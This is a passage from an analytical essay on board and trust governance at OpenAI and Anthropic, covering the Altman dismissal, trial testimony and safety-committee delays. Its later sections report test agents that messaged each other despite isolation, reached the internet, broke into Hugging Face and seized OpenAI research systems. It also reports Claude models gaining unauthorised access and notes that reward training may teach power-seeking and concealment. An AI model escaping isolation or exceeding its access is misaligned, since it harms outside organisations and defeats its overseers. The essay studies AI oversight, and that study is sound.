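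Suppose the trustees think the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model. They could first try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could remove the directors they had elected and appoint others. The new directors would have to win a board vote to order the chief executive to wait, or to dismiss him. The trustees would need to hear about the model early enough to do all this. Even then, the new directors might read the test results and side with management.

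Anthropic's directors could also give investors' returns some weight in a release decision, because their ordinary duty to balance profit against other interests still applies. OpenAI's rule forbids this on safety issues.

The trust has a majority of four seats on the seven-seat board, but according to Zinner, filling one of those four requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust can fill only three seats, the same number as the founders.

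Something similar had already happened before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation in early October 2026. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. If the two groups had disagreed, his side would have won without any rule change. But directors don't have to vote with the people who elected them, and the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

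The same certificate gave the trust a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The purpose, as loops interprets it, is to let the trust act through its directors before it is too late. The right is useful because a body that only chooses directors may otherwise know very little about the company's plans.

Zinner reports that the trustees choose each other by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would usually require independent directors on this committee, but Anthropic has used an exemption for companies controlled by a single holder, in this case the trust.

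The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Neither shareholders nor the public can vote out a trustee who turns out to be timid.

### Who can change or end the trust

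A trust is a weak check on opponents who can abolish it, so the rules for abolishing it matter as much as its powers.

Before the listing, Anthropic described those rules only in general terms. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Anthropic confirmed that stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

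loops looked for such a power in the certificate of incorporation and didn't find one. The certificate did contain a way to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, but that needed the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

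Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1 later that month. Some earlier reports give the threshold for overriding the trust as 85%. That figure comes from an older certificate, and Anthropic has since rewritten its charter and created Class E and Class F, so 85% may no longer apply. Readers can check the current threshold in the filed trust agreement.

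The groups involved have also changed. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them, though his list of main findings gives no percentage. The founders can already win any general vote alone, so if he is right, the employees presumably have their say through a separate Class E vote. Stokel-Walker similarly found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

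Suppose, for illustration, that ending the trust took 85% of the general vote. The founders' 50.1% would be enough to block it, so outside investors could no longer end the trust by themselves, however large their stake. If the founders wanted to end the trust, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

This would protect the trust from investors, but much less from the founders. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees tried to stop them, the outcome could depend on which side the employees took. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in November 2023, when many owned shares that were rising in value. Anthropic's employees could have similar reasons to back the founders. But some may have joined because they worry about AI, so the requirement to win employees' support could just as well protect the trust.

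Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T will cease to exist or pass to someone else. It says this is to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to the Reuters report, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But without Class T, nobody would have a special right to replace directors who followed them badly, and if Class T had a new holder, that right would belong to someone who might not be bound by the mission.

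### Founder control without a trust

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, founders hold about half the votes or more, and no outside body elects directors. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' voting power comes from a class of shares that carry ten votes each. If Alphabet's two founders vote together, they need little support from other shareholders to win.

Even if all of Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model, the trust could in principle form a board majority against them. Nobody inside Meta has that power over Mark Zuckerberg, so only courts and governments could permanently overrule him.

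Anthropic's founders have more secure control than Zuckerberg in another respect. His majority comes from shares he owns, and he would lose it if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's founders began with modest individual stakes, which is part of why they wanted a special share, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Class F now gives them a majority of the general vote as long as at least three of them stay.

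Concentrated votes can make a company either more or less cautious. A founder with a majority of the votes can order an expensive delay that no investor can block, or ignore every director who asks for one. Hart and Zingales recommended shares with unequal votes as a defence against drift towards profit, but such shares protect only what the founder wants. Anthropic describes its founders in its S-1 as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Shareholders in all four companies have to trust that their founders are good stewards, but only Anthropic has given somebody else most of the board seats in case they are not.

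### Whether the trust's powers are hollow

The best-known criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust came from AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies. Its post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, adds that the trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024.

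The designers had already defended the stockholders' power as a "failsafe" in case the trustees, a handful of people with no money at stake, misused their position. They planned for the required supermajority to rise as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment grew. They called the trust a "modest experiment", which implies they expected to get some of it wrong.

Fried and Reiter go further than the designers. Fortune reports that their paper on Ben & Jerry's ranks Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because investors can end it. Fried and Reiter see this as the trust's main advantage, while AI Lab Watch considers it the trust's great weakness. They disagree about whether investors who want their money back or guardians whom nobody can remove are more dangerous at a company building powerful AI.

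A high threshold gives trustees a good deal of independence in ordinary disputes, because large groups of shareholders seldom agree. They would agree most easily when the trust was costing all of them money, for example by imposing a long delay on a profitable model. The failsafe is therefore most likely to work against the trust in the kind of case the trust exists for. This was a serious objection before the listing. It has less force now if investors can't act without the founders, and the equivalent worry is that the founders and employees might act together.

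Publishing the agreement has also dealt with the complaint about secrecy. Outside lawyers can now examine the terms and argue about specific clauses, which they couldn't do when AI Lab Watch was writing.

Mowshowitz has a different criticism, and changing the voting rules would not address it. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The S-1 lists AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. But trustees with a secure legal position could still choose directors who are excellent at running a company and have no particular interest in slowing it down.

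### Powers that leave no record

Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that give them a say over when the company can draw on promised financing. Zinner points out that the contracts don't show that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

OpenAI's terms produce little public information about what its Safety and Security Committee does. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish which releases it questioned, delayed or halted. The Group must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Senior executives must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet it twice a year.

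Anthropic's trust is easier to observe in one respect, because a listed company has to announce changes to its board. Investors would hear within days if the trustees removed a director, but they probably wouldn't hear if a trustee privately persuaded a director to ask for another month of testing. The same documents would allow trustees to have such conversations before every release or never to ask a question.

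## Who sits on the boards

The people who hold these legal powers vary in how much they know about AI and in whether they earn money from the company they oversee. In the tables below, a person has AI safety expertise if they had worked on the dangers of advanced AI as a researcher, policy specialist or manager before taking the seat. The business or finance category includes economists, and the government category excludes service on outside advisory panels. A financial tie can be a job at the company, a stake in it, or a role at a firm that does business with it. A dash means that no tie has come to light, though one may exist.

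### OpenAI's three boards

"2023" refers to OpenAI's board just before it dismissed Sam Altman that November, "2024" to the board at the end of that year, and "2026" to the OpenAI Foundation's board in late 2026.

| Director | On the board | AI safety | Business or finance | Government or military | Financial tie to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | 2023, 2024, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Chief executive; stakes in firms that deal with OpenAI |
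| Adam D'Angelo | 2023, 2024, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Runs Quora, a customer; stake in a supplier |
| Greg Brockman | 2023 | No | Yes | No | President |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2023 | Yes | No | No | Chief scientist |
| Helen Toner | 2023 | Yes | No | No | – |
| Tasha McCauley | 2023 | Borderline | Yes | No | – |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2024, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, a business partner |
| Larry Summers | 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | – |
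| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024, 2026 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024, 2026 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Fidji Simo | 2024 | No | Yes | No | Ran Instacart, a customer |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024, 2026 | No | No | Yes | – |
| Zico Kolter | 2024, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Co-founded Gray Swan, which has tested OpenAI's models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2026 | No | Yes | No | Founded a firm that invests in data centres |
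| David Vélez | 2026 | No | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | 2026 | No | Yes | No | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Former employee (2017–2021) |

In November 2023, two of OpenAI's six directors had worked on AI safety. Sutskever co-led a team studying how to control AI smarter than people, and Toner was a policy researcher at Georgetown University. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had advised an AI policy institute, could be counted as a third.

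The OpenAI board that took over in March 2024 had seven members, none of them an AI safety specialist. OpenAI said its three new members, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, had experience leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, added cybersecurity expertise in June. In August, OpenAI appointed Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, specifically for his knowledge of AI safety. Of the board members who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

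OpenAI (2024) announced the new board's first safety committee in May. Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own safety decisions until he left the committee in September.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

For Anthropic, "2023" is the year it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust and "2026" is October of that year.

| Person | Seat | AI safety | Business or finance | Government or military | Financial tie to Anthropic |
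| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Director, 2023 and 2026 | Yes | No | No | Chief executive and founder |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Director, 2023 and 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | President and founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director, 2023 and 2026 | No | Yes | No | Works for Spark Capital, an investor |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Director, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Employer's main donor had invested |
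| Reed Hastings | Director, 2026 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Chris Liddell | Director, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, 2026 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Trustee, 2023 and 2026 | No | No | No | – |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, 2023 | Yes | No | No | – |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Kanika Bahl | Trustee, 2023 | No | No | No | – |
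| Zachary Robinson | Trustee, 2023 | No | No | No | – |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee, 2026 | No | No | Yes | – |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee, 2026 | No | No | No | – |

Christiano, who appears in both tables, was one of the trust's first five members and left in 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Matheny, who runs the policy research institute RAND Corporation, had already left. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, found it "maybe quite concerning" that the trust might have lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them.

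Bahl and Robinson, who both ran charities, ended their terms in January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI, joined at the same time. Anthropic (2026) said that AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole, so the trust needs people who understand more than technology and business. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Stubbs, an astrophysicist, joined in October, after which one seat remained empty.

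Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, but evidently they can leave for a paid job there. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to stay on good terms with management, though there is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did.

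Before Stubbs joined the trust, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, judged that it was probably strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weaker on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. But a career is only a rough guide to what someone worries about. Kingston also notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

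The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The majority lasted 38 days, until Jay Kreps, a software executive the trust had chosen in 2024, resigned.

Outsiders had to work out which directors made up the trust's majority. Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff, when it announced his appointment, so loops counted him by elimination. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. If so, the majority depended on one of the executives the trust was supposed to oversee.

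By October 2026, the only members of Anthropic's trust or board with a background in AI safety were the two Amodeis, who run the company. OpenAI has two outside specialists, Kolter and Christiano, who vote on the committee that can halt a release but are only observers on OpenAI Group's board. So neither company has an outside AI safety specialist voting on the board that runs the business.

### Two bankers and a safety researcher

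OpenAI made three appointments in 2026. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, where his job included limiting the risks a profitable business took.

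Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI, and later founded a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems will do what people intend. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

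In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He described these as rough statements of belief, not the output of a model.

Christiano thinks AI that can do AI research without people could arrive in several months or several years. These systems would then build better ones, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Companies train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may also teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents persuaded him that this danger is no longer only theoretical. If companies build AI far more capable than people before solving this problem, he expects humanity to lose control permanently.

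Christiano doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially, including by slowing development where necessary. He said his joining neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices. His percentages describe the risk for the world as a whole, so readers can't infer from them how dangerous a model would have to be before he voted to hold it back.

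### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the Group's entire board, so every voting director of the company is also responsible for the nonprofit. OpenAI says it set up the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together.

Directors who sit on both boards hear what the company is planning, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a separate board might know much less. But when the Foundation reviews a decision by the Group, most of its directors have already had a say in it. Christiano and Kolter could persuade the other nine directors but couldn't outvote them.

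The balance is closer on the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If Christiano's arrival is the only change since then, two of its five members sit only on the Foundation's board, so they would need one more vote for a majority.

### Directors' other business interests

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that most of the company's directors have business interests that could affect their judgement. Some run companies that are important customers, and others have investments in the industry. OpenAI's website features both Nubank and BNY as customers.

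*OpenAI Report Card*, an online scorecard by critics of the restructuring, says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. It also says that Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI, and that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. The scorecard calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation.

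These complaints are about contracts, and some matter more to safety decisions than others. A three-month delay to an OpenAI model would hardly affect a bank the size of BNY. D'Angelo's reported stake in a supplier of computing power is more relevant, although nobody has shown that it changed his vote. The supplier gains when OpenAI expands quickly, and D'Angelo sits on the committee that can halt releases.

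OpenAI's main public answer is that its directors are independent. The list it published before the 2026 appointments described every director except Altman that way. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy. Not For Private Gain accepts that the board has the required independent majority if only employees and managers count as not independent, but calls for OpenAI to publish the standard it uses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either, so outsiders can't check whether directors with a stake in a supplier have to recuse themselves from decisions about that supplier.

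### Expertise or standing

Critics of both companies want more directors who can recognise a danger for themselves. Directors who already understand test reports can learn from them faster, and may notice that an important test is missing when other directors would depend on management to tell them. Independence also matters, because a director who sees a danger may still stay quiet if speaking up is against their own interests.

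The companies' own announcements put more weight on experience of running large institutions. Daniela Amodei welcomed Narasimhan as someone who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Taylor said in 2024 that the new directors would help the board "oversee OpenAI's growth". A good argument for this preference is that executives have to bring problems to the board, and staff and investors have to accept its decisions. OpenAI's 2023 board had the largest share of AI safety specialists of the company's three boards, and its dismissal of Altman was reversed within days.

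The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 suggests that expertise is of limited use without information. The agents had been exchanging messages since May, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Kolter, a specialist, chaired the safety committee throughout. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

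A few full-time analysts with access to test results might therefore improve oversight more than another eminent director would. Two companies are too few to settle the argument, but research on directors and product recalls in older industries covers many more cases.

### What happened after the appointments

OpenAI's safety committee is the best candidate for a change that resulted from new board membership. The rebuilt board created it in May 2024, about two months after the new directors arrived, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. But senior safety staff had just left the company, so even the old board might have felt pressure to do something similar.

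Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had held up releases on other occasions, and that management had not pushed back. This is direct evidence that directors changed the timing of releases, but not that Kolter's appointment was the reason. His published testimony doesn't identify the models or explain the committee's concerns, and another chair might have made the same requests.

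OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing its training while it strengthened safeguards, after finding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It then released Astra the week before Christiano joined the board, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report. Christiano was therefore not a director for any of these decisions. OpenAI hasn't published how he has voted since, or whether Vélez and Vince have ever taken a position on a model.

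There is even less public evidence about Anthropic. The trust's appointees gained a board majority in April 2026 and lost it in May, and no public document connects either event to a decision about a model. There is also no public record of a release that the original trustees questioned and their successors allowed.

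## What boards did when tested

Almost everything the public knows about how directors and trustees at AI developers act under pressure comes from four episodes, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The earliest was the only one in which a board and a chief executive fought openly.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, so the four directors who wanted him out (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) did not need investors' consent. They could in principle have ordered the company to hold back a model, but they had no safety committee to examine one.

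In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, played in court in May 2026, McCauley said the directors had learned of the problems largely from people inside the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that she listed resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that other senior leaders had raised about Altman. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer told the court that Sutskever had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Altman disputed the lawyer's characterisation and testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

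Management had complaints about the directors too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that he had supported removing Toner from the board, though he gave no reason. He had also wanted D'Angelo to leave or at least stay out of some decisions, because D'Angelo's company had launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

McCauley said that after the dismissal, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

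The board's legal powers did not change in those four days. The directors presumably gave way because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company without its staff. Altman's real authority came from the willingness of hundreds of people to quit in support of him, whereas managers in Aghion and Tirole's model gain it by knowing more than the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the board that took over. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, it found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. That finding suited OpenAI, which announced it together with the news that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company. But people on both sides give much the same account. Altman testified that there was "a breakdown of trust between me and the board".

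McCauley's account differs from the review mainly in what she thought the distrust meant. She testified that she increasingly doubted the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who can't believe their chief executive also can't rely on what he tells them about a model's test results. On her account, Altman's honesty was therefore a safety issue, even though he and the board weren't arguing about any particular model.

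The episode is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a release, because there is no public sign that the directors were trying to stop one. It is much stronger evidence that employees and investors can reverse a board's most drastic decision within a week. Directors who remember it may be slower to confront a chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

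### What the trial heard about skipped reviews

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. It produced sworn evidence about how OpenAI makes safety decisions, which outsiders almost never get. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, wanted the lawyers to stick to Musk's claims. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

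Some of the evidence concerned models that OpenAI had allegedly released without review by its Deployment Safety Board, an internal body separate from the board of directors. Discussing one such release, Campbell said she didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyer told the court that Toner and McCauley had accused Altman of lying about OpenAI's safety processes.

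The most specific allegation was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Steven Molo, who led Musk's legal team, made the allegation and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit's board should make of such conduct. Schizer said that a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's account was true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour as an expert.

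If the allegation is true, Altman had found an easy way to avoid the board's oversight. A chief executive who openly overrules a safety review may have to defend that decision to the directors, but if he says a model doesn't need a review, they may never learn that there was a decision to make.

The court did not decide whether any of this happened. On 18 May, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal time limits of two to three years had run out. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

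So the verdict did not change how credible the testimony is. It was given under oath, mostly by people who had something at stake. Musk owns a competing developer, xAI. Toner and McCauley had left the board after losing a fight with Altman. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Campbell's evidence is a little more persuasive because some of it went against the side that called her. Under cross-examination, she said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

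### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter's testimony for OpenAI on 12 May is the clearest public evidence that directors have changed the timing of an AI developer's model releases. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had obtained delays, two of them by formal request, and that management had not resisted.

Kolter testified under oath, and even critics of OpenAI accept his account. *Not For Private Gain* cites the transcript and calls it encouraging that the committee has been able to use its powers.

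According to the trial transcript, Kolter said OpenAI's committee had "sort of formally requested" delays to models. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, wrote that it had "formally delayed" them. The difference is important to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who ask who inside a company can stop a model and specifically exclude people who can only request a delay. OpenAI's committee can stop a model, but Kolter described no occasion on which it had to use that power against an unwilling chief executive.

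Executives may have agreed to the delays because they knew the committee could insist, because the delays were short, or because they had their own doubts about the models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show which. A three-day wait for a missing test result would be good practice, whereas a two-month delay to a major model during a race with competitors would show that directors can make the company accept a serious disadvantage.

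It is also unclear how often the committee steps in. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his own experience covered at most 21 months. Two formal requests in that time could mean that the committee is easily satisfied, that OpenAI's staff usually catch problems first, or that executives don't bring it models they expect it to question. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish when and how the committee used its authority.

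Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He knows more about this than most outsiders, but he was also defending a process he helps to run.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less support to the view that the nonprofit oversees the business. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the oversight OpenAI promised to two state attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role, but he did not mention the nonprofit's committee that can halt a release.

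### The tests that reached Hugging Face

On the day Kolter testified, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run left a message for agents it was not supposed to be able to contact. Two months later, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

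| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders who later handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Behaved suspiciously during a test | OpenAI's responders linked the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it |
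| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, tightened access and began repairs |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the break-in |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible |
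| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its role and said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review |

Staff let the tests continue on 27 June and restarted them after the repairs in July. OpenAI has since said that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It attributes the failure partly to weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings.

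The *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed a more general warning to top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. Marcus (2026) quotes this report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and argues that the board should be held liable if it does nothing about it. If the report is accurate, people senior enough to brief the directors knew of the concern, but it isn't public whether they told the directors.

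The committee first appears in public accounts of the incident on 21 July, after the damage was done. In its disclosure that day, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their impact. A week later it promised to go over its findings with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. OpenAI's long public account in August of what went wrong and how it would respond doesn't mention the committee. "Oversight" could mean that directors questioned the findings and demanded changes, or that they listened to presentations.

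The committee's best-documented power, to delay a release, would not have helped here, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The directors also oversee how OpenAI develops models, but to use that oversight they would have had to ask about the tests before anything went visibly wrong.

Part-time directors could hardly have intervened during the attack, most of which took place over a weekend, but they could have set conditions on the tests in advance. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A committee that had insisted on monitoring all such tests might have prevented the break-in without stopping a model.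 Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue for rules set in advance, citing stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a fixed level so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed major training runs and moved staff onto security and safety work, which it said significantly set back its research. It also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

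These are substantial safety decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether directors had any part in them. OpenAI attributes the stricter safeguards to the incident and to the hacking abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It might have taken the same steps without any involvement from the board.

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate harm was limited, but he notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Observers told him the incident was the first real case of AI escaping control in the way researchers had long feared.

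### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published far more about this incident than companies usually do about their failures, and it let two outside research groups publish their own findings. However, its early statements made it look better than the full record does. The 21 July disclosure said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, and OpenAI didn't connect the two until a day later.

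A week after the disclosure, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to the investigation, a model from the same family as Astra had used material left behind by earlier agents to gain administrator access inside OpenAI during a separate test. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's July statement, which covered only the attack on Hugging Face. But anyone deciding whether to release Astra would have wanted to know about the incident in the separate test, and OpenAI hasn't said when the committee learned of it.

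Members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI were not satisfied either. Senator Josh Hawley objected that the company had redacted "many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI also fired safety staff who had helped investigate the incident.

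After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A Meta model did something similar. Not For Private Gain attributes both companies' incidents to outside contractors' configuration errors and considers OpenAI's more serious. Anthropic's trustees and Meta's directors still had reason to ask hard questions, but neither group is publicly known to have done so.

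### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the general public for the time being, because of the model's hacking abilities. It offered Mythos to about 40 organisations, for defensive work only, through Project Glasswing. Participants included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to secure important software before attackers had similar tools.

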